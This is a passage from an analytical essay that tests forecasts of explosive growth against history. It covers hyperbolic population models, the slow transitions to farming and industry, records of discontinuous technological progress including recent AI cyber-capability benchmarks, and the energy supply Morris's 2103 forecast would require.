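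Writers disagree about when the formula failed. In 1987 the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in Science, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of the formula in 1994. But *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the divergence in the late 1970s. Both dates make sense, because the growth rate fell below the formula's before the total population did. In the 1970s population grew by slightly less than the 1.9 per cent a year that the formula required, and in the 1980s it grew by 1.8 per cent a year when the formula required 2.4. But by then population was about an eighth higher than the formula's figure, and it stayed above the formula until the mid-1990s.

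People began having fewer children as they became richer and more of them went to school. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) puts the world's fertility rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in the Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, thinks the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic phase as a permanent law.

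The formula also had a weakness that better data would not have fixed. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the formula from positive feedback, in which each person becomes more productive as the population grows. The derivation uses an approximation that holds only while this effect is small. Near the final date the effect is enormous, so the derivation does not support the formula's most dramatic predictions.

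### More people, more ideas

The 1960 article barely explained why growth should speed up. The economist Michael Kremer gave a reason in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Inventing something takes the same resources however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them.

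Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that better technology leads to more people rather than richer people. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to population, and population keeps pace with technology, so the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. This is the rule for hyperbolic growth. Kremer's figures roughly fit it between 1500 and 1960, when population rose about sevenfold and its growth rate rose about eightfold, from 0.25 to 2 per cent a year.

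The most populous countries have not always been the most inventive. Kremer answers this objection by arguing that ideas spread, so over long periods the population that matters is the world's. To test the link between population and invention, he needed places that ideas from elsewhere could not reach. Rising seas created some at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, by flooding the land bridges between several regions, which then had almost no contact until about 1500.

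| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 |

If the regions started with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more potential inventors. By 1500 their technology ranked in the same order as their size. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions still inhabited and 1 in 120 for all five.

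The odds overstate the strength of this clever test because they allow for only one alternative, pure luck. The Old World also had more plants and animals worth domesticating, and much of Australia is desert. The Tasmanians also lost skills they once had, such as making bone tools, which suggests that a few thousand isolated people struggle to keep what they know. That loss is much weaker evidence that eight billion people invent twice as fast as four billion.

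Kremer allowed for the possibility that the 1960 formula would stop holding, so its failure does not refute him. In the fuller version of his model, incomes slowly rise because population cannot grow fast enough to absorb every improvement in technology. If people have fewer children once they are rich enough, population growth eventually falls.

### Growth in steps

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted a different curve to much the same history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models two million years of world economic output as three periods of exponential growth. In the revised version of May 2000, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, which took over around 4900 BC. The doubling time for industry is 6.3 years. The world economy has never grown that fast, because in the model the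 change from farming to industry is so gradual that it was still under way.

Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7 per cent on average, while the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004, misses by 10 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because Hanson's curve ought to fit better with eight adjustable parameters than a simple hyperbola does with two or three.

In this account, a new mode of growth starts as a small, faster-growing sector and eventually takes over the whole economy. Hanson adds that most fast-growing sectors never take over, because the size of the surrounding economy slows them down as they grow. The rapid growth of AI computing is therefore consistent with either the start of a new mode or an ordinary boom.

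Hanson then asks what would happen if growth sped up again as it did before. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Similar ratios would give the next mode a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The December 2000 version of the paper (Hanson 2000) gives this time in days. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year. But hunting and farming each lasted for eight or nine doublings of output, and at that pace eight doublings would take less than four months.

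These numbers deserve very little confidence, since they come from two or three transitions. The predicted dates deserve even less. If industry lasted for as many doublings as the modes before it, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when Hanson published that version. A variant with four modes gives 1963, 2032 and 2066. His curve is also too steep for recent decades. It has industry overtaking the older economy in 2020 and implies growth of about 5.5 per cent a year at that point. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7 per cent a year.

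### Growth with luck in it

Smooth curves have no room for plagues, wars or an early invention of the wheel. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a study for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, put chance into the equation. In simplified form it is

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is the output of the world economy, s is a constant, and δ (delta) covers steady influences such as machines wearing out. If B is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on the economy's size, and growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is above zero, larger economies grow faster, and the curve heads for a mathematical singularity.

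Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using estimates of output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Each time the economy doubles, the part of its growth rate that depends on size is multiplied by about 1.46, so each doubling takes roughly two thirds as long as the last. In simulations starting from 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the runs, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

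The 1 in 10^69 figure assumes the equation is right and allows only for bad luck. Like any probability calculated from a model, it leaves out the chance that the model itself is wrong, which is far higher.

Roodman tested for this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted the model to the data before a given year, simulated many paths up to that year and checked where actual output fell among them. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly from low to high. Instead, the model predicted too little growth during the industrial revolution and too much in recent decades. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations, and all four results since 1990 are low.

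The gap has since widened. Without the random shocks, Roodman's curve passes about $140 trillion in 1990 dollars in 2026, when it is growing by nearly 9 per cent a year, and reaches $500 trillion in 2037. World output was $74 trillion in 2019 and has grown by about 3 per cent a year since, including the pandemic, which puts it near $90 trillion. Roodman's range for the date of the singularity runs to 2063, so this does not rule the model out, but the economy would have to start accelerating soon.

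He takes the curve seriously mainly because it follows from ordinary growth theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. The next generation can invest four times as much, adding four units to each input. This triples every input and raises output ninefold, to 36. With technology fixed, output would only double each generation. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that technology or population grows at a rate that output does not affect.

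Americans have nevertheless had steady growth since the nineteenth century. Roodman finds this harder to explain than acceleration, and he suspects it may be a pause of a century or two. He treats the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable rather than a real possibility, and when he adds natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated explosion turns into a crash. On that reading, the long record fits Morris's Nightfall about as well as his Singularity.

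### How much the early data can show

All of these curves depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Ben Garfinkel checked the sources of those estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological data that economists had not used, and the better series did not show steady acceleration before modern times. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and thinks a single transition fits at least as well.

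An error in one population estimate could reverse the older trend. In Kremer's table, population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rose from 0.037 per cent a year in the first period to 0.061 per cent in the second. If the population in AD 1 was instead 255 million, 50 per cent above Kremer's figure, growth fell from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent a year. Errors of that size are quite possible in estimates for the ancient world.

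In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano largely concedes the point about the data. But he argues that discarding bad evidence for a smooth curve leaves people less certain and does not favour the alternative, a series of separate periods of exponential growth. He adds that this alternative needs more adjustable numbers, and that historians' sense that farming and industry were sharp breaks may be folklore. In the same discussion, Roodman objects that Garfinkel mostly attacks Kremer's strict version, in which growth is proportional to size (B = 1), when any B above zero produces a singularity if it persists. Roodman admits that the data are very bad.

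Christiano's best evidence comes from the better-documented centuries. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double. The doubling that ended in 1765 took about 200 years, and the next took about 100. Two doublings of 40 years followed, then one of 20 and one of 15, which ended in 1975. A single transition spread over two centuries could produce that sequence, though one abrupt step could not. It would also explain why the next doubling took 20 years and the one after it longer still.

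The result of a newer test falls between the two camps' positions. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted one divided by world population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line. Using data up to 2023, he finds such a line only between about 1700 and 2000. Before 3000 BC, population grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then began to accelerate, but so slowly that the curve would not have become infinite until 3130. Around 1700 the number of people added each year quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to industry and fossil fuels, and population began to follow a hyperbola that would become infinite in 2030. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also dates the start of the break to about 1700, using a model in which history must pass through six improbable steps.

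Yakovenko's result supports Garfinkel on the break, which is better documented than the slow acceleration before it. On the acceleration, the result supports Garfinkel's critics, but there Yakovenko has to use early estimates with the same weaknesses as Kremer's. His forecast is less convincing. He predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, instead of becoming infinite, and then decline in a mirror image of its rise. The world had 8.06 billion people in 2023 and has been adding about 70 million a year, so it has probably passed his maximum already. The United Nations expects about two billion more people.

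### Whether AI could restart the loop

The main reply is that the loop Kremer described existed but broke for a reason AI could remove. Tom Davidson makes this argument most fully in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*. He dates the break to about 1880, when extra output stopped leading to more people, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. If extra output can instead buy AIs that do research, the loop is complete again. It could also run faster than before. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that in the old loop, doubling times much below 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility.

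Unlike a hyperbolic curve alone, this argument explains why growth sped up and why it stopped speeding up. It also doesn't depend on accurate figures for the Bronze Age. Holden Karnofsky, whose case for a transformative century relies on the same loop, calls the historical fit reasonable but ambiguous in *A note on historical economic growth*. Davidson was also cautious. In an estimate published by Open Philanthropy, he gave at least a 25 per cent chance that by 2100 the world economy will double only about every 50 years.

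Even if the loop is complete, growth may not accelerate. The loop in Kremer's model was unusually strong. In his equations, if land accounts for a third of production, eight times as many people on the same land each produce half as much. Doubling technology exactly offsets that drop, so the same land can support eight times as many people, all of them potential inventors. By contrast, AI software that becomes twice as efficient on a fixed stock of chips does only twice as much research.

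This makes a large difference to the research equation. With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.25, the slower of the earlier examples, λ + φ is 0.75, so AI on fixed chips falls below the threshold of 1 for accelerating growth. In Kremer's world, λ counts three times because a doubling of technology brings three doublings of people, which raises the sum to 1.75. Even if ideas became harder to find at the same rate in both cases, growth would accelerate only in the human loop. Letting AI companies spend their growing income on more chips would strengthen the machine loop, perhaps enough for growth to accelerate there too. In Roodman's simulations, growth explodes even though each advance makes the next one harder, because rising output funds ever more research. But that assumes every input can keep expanding, including those that AI cannot yet supply.

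The twentieth century also poses a problem for the reply. Higher output no longer led to more children, but it still led to more researchers. Rich countries educated far more people and employed a growing share of them in science and engineering, so the number of researchers grew much faster than the population. Yet income per person in the United States kept growing at about the same rate. Davidson can answer that this was a one-off shift, since no country can employ more than all of its people in research, and that AI has no such limit. That is true, but it means the past hundred years contain no example of the acceleration he has in mind.

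Past growth is therefore good evidence that growth rates can change enormously, but not that they are about to. Evidence for a restored loop has to come from measurements of AI research itself, such as those by Cunningham and colleagues.

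## How abrupt were earlier transformations?

Morris expects a change as abrupt as the arrival of farming or industry. Each of those took much longer than a human life, though both look like sudden breaks on a graph of fifteen thousand years. Many of the people who lived through them had no idea anything unusual was happening.

### Farming

Wild wheat drops its grain when it ripens, while domesticated wheat keeps it until it is threshed. People who harvested and resowed grain favoured the plants that had not yet dropped theirs, mostly without meaning to. The two kinds break off the stalk differently, so archaeologists can count them in charred remains and see how fast one replaced the other.

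In 2006 Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox counted wheat remains from Syria and Turkey and found that domestication had taken more than a thousand years. Yet Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies had calculated in 1990, from trials with wild wheat, that farmers using sickles could have domesticated it within two centuries, and perhaps within 20 or 30 years. Rice was also domesticated slowly. At Tianluoshan in eastern China, Dorian Fuller and colleagues found that the domesticated share of the rice rose from 27 to 39 per cent over about 300 years, or roughly one percentage point per human generation, which is too slow for any farmer to have noticed.

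Settled life developed over thousands of years. The Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean were building stone houses by about 12,500 BC, some three thousand years before anyone nearby cultivated crops. Ploughs and kings came thousands of years after the crops. Morris's ice-age hunter-gatherer could not have guessed at villages, kings and a life of ploughing, but would have had to wait some nine thousand years to see all of them.

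Farming could still arrive suddenly for people who did not invent it. It spread across Europe at about a kilometre a year on average, and it was mostly migrants who brought it to Britain, around 4000 BC. Ancient DNA indicates that the migrants' descendants replaced most of the earlier population within a few centuries. A British hunter-gatherer family might have seen its way of life disappear in a few generations, although the transition to farming had been under way elsewhere for five thousand years.

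### The industrial revolution

In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow described Britain's industrial revolution as a "take-off", which he dated to 1783–1802. The growth figures then in use seemed to support him, with growth jumping from 1.1 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to 2.7 per cent in the early nineteenth.

Economic historians have since revised those figures heavily. One reason was that an old index of industrial output covered only 56 per cent of industry, and its compiler scaled up those industries to represent the rest. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, explain that this in effect doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which were growing much faster than anything else. Suppose cotton is a tenth of industry and grows by 6 per cent a year while everything else grows by 1 per cent. Total growth is then 1.5 per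 cent, but counting cotton as a fifth of industry would raise the estimate to 2 per cent. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, says that the older estimates of national income also relied on an unsuitable price index to remove inflation.

Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley published the best-known correction in 1992, and Broadberry and van Leeuwen later rebuilt the figures year by year from farm, industrial and service output. The table gives growth in per cent a year. The older estimate has a single figure for 1761–1800, and its last period ends in 1860.

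| Period | Older estimate | Crafts and Harley | Broadberry and van Leeuwen | Broadberry and van Leeuwen, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | – | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 1760–1780 | 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.1 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.56 |
| 1801–1830 | 2.7 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 0.25 |
| 1830–1870 | 2.5 | – | 2.40 | 1.22 |

The estimates no longer show a jump around 1800. Growth still roughly quadrupled, but this took more than a century, and until 1830 most of the increase went into feeding and housing a larger population. Crafts's review of later research, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), also finds a gradual acceleration.

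Steam contributed little to the early Industrial Revolution. Crafts estimates that it added 0.003 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, which raised productivity by about 0.2 per cent over the seventy years. The nineteenth century's fastest growth in output per hour, about 2 per cent a year, came between 1856 and 1873. That period began 87 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769.

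Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) go further back in *When Did Growth Begin?*, using wages and population in England. When more people work the same land with the same methods, wages should fall. By 1630 English wages and population had returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels, so there had been no lasting gain in productivity over those three centuries. After that, both began to rise together. They date the start of productivity growth to 1600 and estimate that it averaged 2 per cent a decade until 1800, then 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

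This conflicts somewhat with *English Economic Growth*, in which Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues find that income per person was already growing by 0.2 per cent a year between 1270 and 1700. But growth was strongest during the Black Death, which left the survivors with more land each, so some of it did not depend on better methods.

Coal and steam made land less important to production. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a modest break in 1810 partly because they count this change separately from productivity. If they ignored it, they would find a much larger break. I think most readers would consider the escape from the limits of land part of the industrial revolution, however economists count it.

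People at the time would have seen little sign of a revolution in average incomes. Income per person grew by 0.25 per cent a year between 1801 and 1830, or about 7 per cent in total, a gain that a couple of bad harvests could easily hide. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo still expected growth to gradually end as farmers ran short of good land. Work in the cotton industry changed much faster than the national economy. Cotton output rose more than twentyfold between 1770 and 1815. Power looms later cut the number of handloom weavers from about 240,000 in 1820 to about 43,000 in 1850, so a weaver could lose the trade within one working life.

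### Electric motors

The economist Paul David examined a similar delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity usually first replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and put up light single-storey buildings. But few owners would scrap a working factory for these advantages,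 so most waited until it wore out.

Once the productivity gains from electrification began, they came quickly. Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the increase. Electrification was slow if measured from the opening of Edison's power stations, but a factory manager who started work in 1919 would have seen an abrupt change. Gradualists cite the first forty years of this history as a guide to AI, but the rapid growth of the 1920s is also part of it.

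### Jumps in single technologies

National economies average over thousands of products, which smooths out sudden advances in any one of them. To find out how common such advances are, researchers at AI Impacts collected records of progress in particular technologies, from bridges to superconductors. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the measure they used:

size of jump = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

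Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, the researchers compare percentage growth instead.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, the power of the best explosives doubled twice, from half that of TNT, weight for weight, to twice that of TNT. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That was a further eleven doublings, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at the earlier rate of one every 500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact dates and figures, and estimates that the jump was equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

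The cost of explosive power showed no such jump. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920, while an additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development. But *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths.

AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* attributes the jump in explosive power to physics. Nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that an atomic bomb only slightly better than TNT was never possible. However slowly the research went, the first working bomb would have been far ahead of the earlier trend.

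The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was ahead of the trend in crossing speeds in a different way. The fastest liner of 1909 averaged about 26 knots, and the aeroplane averaged 106. At the earlier pace of improvement, ships would have needed some 360 years to gain the other 80 knots. Since ten years had passed, the flight was about 350 years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes had been improving steadily since 1903. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that they could not compete for the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, and by then they were already much faster than ships. Someone who had followed the range and speed of aircraft could have predicted the jump.

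AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. The researchers found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them equal to at least a century. Many of these jumps came in trends with such patchy data that a surprising record meant little. Only 14 of the jumps of a century or more clearly broke from an established trend. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends.

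A rate of 12 in 38 is too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which used a separate sample of 50 technologies, estimates that about four would show a large, clear jump. Such jumps are therefore uncommon, but too frequent for a forecaster to ignore.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve drawn through the earlier records. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The hyperbola reaches infinite size in the late 1860s, but some forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

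Grace also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, had been rising by 0.4 degrees a year. After a jump of 140 years in 1987, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes of pace a quick observation that needs checking. Egypt's pyramids are one exception. They were thousands of years ahead of the trend in building height, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

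### Jumps in AI

The survey included two measures of AI, and neither jumped ahead of its trend by as much as ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that being four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

A better candidate appeared in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before others had a model as good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

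The index mostly measures how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations reported over three and a half times as many serious flaws as in 2025, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so they may have searched harder. The model found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined.

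Seven months is a small fraction of the ten years that AI Impacts required, though it is nearly half the length of Epoch AI's trend line for hacking, which covers little more than a year. Measuring jumps in years also makes them look small wherever progress is fast. When explosives doubled in power every 500 years, a ten-year jump meant an improvement of 1.4 per cent. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled about every three months, so a ten-year jump there would mean forty doublings, or a trillionfold improvement. AI could therefore transform a field without registering in a survey like this one.

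Modest progress can also carry an AI model past a threshold, as it did with aircraft. Mythos Preview can often turn a software flaw into an attack that runs any code the attacker likes, which earlier models could rarely do. Epoch AI expects that wide access to such models would force companies to repair flaws much faster.

For AI in general, the evidence that progress has sped up is better than the evidence that it has jumped. In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that scores on its general index had been rising almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. Mythos Preview fits into that faster trend fairly well. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes it as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that the model is on trend given its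 larger size and the time since earlier models, but regards the renewed ability to build larger models as a break in itself.

### What two cases can establish

Farming and industry show that growth can speed up many times over and stay faster, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely a third such change is. Two transformations in the 11,700 years since the ice age imply a chance of about 1.7 per cent per century. If the count begins with the first *Homo sapiens*, some 300,000 years ago, the figure drops below 0.1 per cent. If more people have more ideas, as Kremer argues, it may make sense to count births instead of years. By the Population Reference Bureau's estimates, about 108 billion people have been born since 8000 BC, and this century should add about 13 billion. On that count, the chance of another transformation this century is about one in five. All three figures are based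 on the same two events, which can't show which way of counting is right.

Earlier transformations are also a poor guide to speed. People in several parts of the world domesticated crops independently, usually over many centuries, so the slowness was probably not due to chance. Industrialisation began only once, so nobody can check whether it had to take a century. Two cases are too few to show that each transformation is about twenty times as fast as the last, which would make the next one take five or ten years.

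The causes of the delays are more informative. Early farmers had to wait for wheat to change, and factory owners waited for their buildings to wear out. AI developers can release a new model within months, so these delays may not apply to software. But Morris's forecast also requires far more energy, and someone has to build the power stations to supply it.

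## Can energy capture rise as far as the forecast needs?

Morris forecasts energy capture of 1.3 million kilocalories per person per day in 2103, which is about 63 kilowatts of continuous power. At that rate, ten billion people would need 630 terawatts (trillion watts). The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, which averages about 19 terawatts. Supply would therefore have to grow 33-fold in 78 years.

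Morris scores only the leading societies, so he did not forecast that much for everyone. If the United States is still one of them and has 350 million people, it would need 22 terawatts, more than the whole world uses now. If instead a billion people in several leading countries used 63 kilowatts each, and the other nine billion stayed at today's world average of 2.3 kilowatts, the total would be about 84 terawatts.

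| | Past growth per year | Growth per year needed by 2103 |
|---|---|---|
| World supply, with everyone at 63 kilowatts | 2.4% (1950–2025) | 4.6% |
| World supply, with a billion people at 63 kilowatts | 2.4% (1950–2025) | 1.9% |
| Energy per person in the leading Western society | 0.9% (1900–2000) | 2.5% |

World energy capture could reach the level in the smaller version of the forecast even if it grew more slowly than it has over the past 75 years. The difficulty is in the leading countries. Each American would have to use about seven times as much energy as now, but Americans' energy use has been falling.

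The version of the forecast that covers everyone requires growth of 4.6 per cent a year, far faster than the record supports. Much of the past growth in the world's energy use came from rising population, and energy use per person rose by only about 0.8 per cent a year. Electricity use is growing faster than energy use as a whole, but still too slowly. *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, forecasts growth of 3.6 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030. Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite* reports that the IEA expects North America's energy needs to stay roughly flat until 2050. If they do, Americans' energy use per person would have to grow by almost 4 per cent a year after 2050 to reach Morris's figure on time.

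### Why energy use per person levelled off

Morris puts energy capture in the most developed Western societies at 38,000 kilocalories per person per day in 1800, 92,000 in 1900 and 230,000 in 2000. But Americans already used almost as much energy per person in 1970 as in 2000, so nearly all of the twentieth century's growth had come by 1970.

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer, built much of his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* around this break. He named the earlier trend the Henry Adams curve, after the historian who noticed how fast coal power was growing. Hall estimates that usable energy grew about 7 per cent a year over three centuries, with 3 points coming from population growth, 2 from better efficiency and 2 from rising energy use per person. If energy use per person had kept growing at that rate after 1970, Americans would reach 1.3 million kilocalories around 2060, some forty years before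 Morris's date.

Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog, overstates the loss by claiming that people would now use about 30 times as much energy each if the trend had continued. Growth of 7 per cent a year does multiply a quantity by about 30 over fifty years, but that rate includes growth in population and efficiency. At 2 per cent, the rate for energy use per person alone, the factor is less than three.

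Even the 2 per cent depends on which kinds of energy one counts. By Morris's estimates, fossil fuel use per person grew by 1.8 per cent a year in the nineteenth century, close to Hall's rate, but total energy capture grew by only 0.9 per cent because wood, food and animal feed grew much more slowly. A reader of Hanson's post also doubts that there was ever one long curve, and instead sees a coal era that levelled off between the world wars and an oil era that levelled off later. If that is right, 1970 was the end of the oil era and a new source could start another rise, as Morris's account of hard ceilings also suggests.

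Hall blames regulation for the break. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* quotes the policy writer Brink Lindsey, whom Hall persuaded. Lindsey writes that before reading Hall, he would have taken the flat line as a sign that information technology was letting the economy do more with less. He found Hall especially convincing on nuclear power. In the 1950s and 1960s, the cost of new plants fell by about 25 per cent with each doubling of capacity, until, Hall argues, regulation stopped the decline. Lindsey's claim that the United States has not approved and then built a new plant since 1974 is out of date, because two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, licensed in 2012, opened in 2023 and 2024. But they are hardly an encouraging exception, since they cost more than twice as much as planned.

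France is a fair test of Hall's explanation. It kept building reactors through the 1980s and came to get most of its electricity from them, yet French energy use per person also levelled off, at around half the American level. Cheaper reactors would probably have given Americans cleaner electricity, but it is much less clear that they would have led them to use several times as much energy.

Prices fit the timing better. Oil roughly quadrupled in price in 1973–74 and rose steeply again at the end of the decade. But oil was cheap in most years between 1986 and 2000, and American energy use per person only climbed back to about its 1973 level.

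Efficiency cannot be the whole answer either, because it was improving throughout the period when energy use rose. People may have changed what they did with the savings. A family that cannot afford to heat every room will use a better boiler to heat more of them, but a family whose house is already warm will burn less gas. The shift towards services also holds down energy use. As people get richer, they spend more on health care and software, which need less energy per dollar than steel, and some of the steel they still buy is made abroad.

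Economic growth still seems to need more energy, but less and less per unit of output. The Energy Institute reports that world energy demand has grown sixfold in 75 years, while the world economy has grown 14-fold. American income per person has more than doubled since 1973, while energy use per person has fallen. AI may continue this pattern. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that an AI-driven boost to economic growth would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, since most of the extra output would come from knowledge-intensive services in rich countries.

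Some of the fall also comes from how people measure energy. About two thirds of primary energy escapes as heat before it does anything useful, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026). An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one. A country that switched to solar power and electric cars would therefore lose points on Morris's index even if its people drove just as far. An efficient electric economy might need only about 21 kilowatts per person to do what would take 63 kilowatts today, or 210 terawatts for ten billion people.

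At either figure, people would need to find uses for the energy. Hall suggests flying. A light aircraft burns fuel at about 300 kilowatts, so flying for an hour every day would average about 12 kilowatts. Computing could use much more. The kind of chip that trained leading AI models of 2024 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 63 kilowatts per person would run 45 chips for each person.

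### Sunlight, nuclear power and fusion

About 90,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface, more than 140 times the 630 terawatts that ten billion people would use at 63 kilowatts each. A square metre in a sunny place receives about 200 watts, averaged over day and night, and a panel turns about a fifth of that, or 40 watts, into electricity. Generating 630 terawatts would therefore take nearly 16 million square kilometres of panels, more than a tenth of the world's land. The 22 terawatts for the United States would take about 550,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of France.

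Falling costs are the best reason to take such numbers seriously. The price of solar panels has fallen by about a fifth each time the total ever made has doubled, and by more than 99 per cent since the mid-1970s. Battery packs, which make solar power usable at night, cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and about $115 in 2024.

Solar output grew by 30 per cent in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, and Révolution Énergétique puts the year's total at 2,723 terawatt-hours, an average of 0.31 terawatts. At 30 per cent a year, output would double eleven times and reach 630 terawatts in 29 years. But GreenTech Lead's *Global Energy Demand Growth Slows in 2025 as Solar PV Leads Surge* gives the increase in 2025 as 600 terawatt-hours. If solar added only that amount every year, reaching 630 terawatts would take about 9,000 years.

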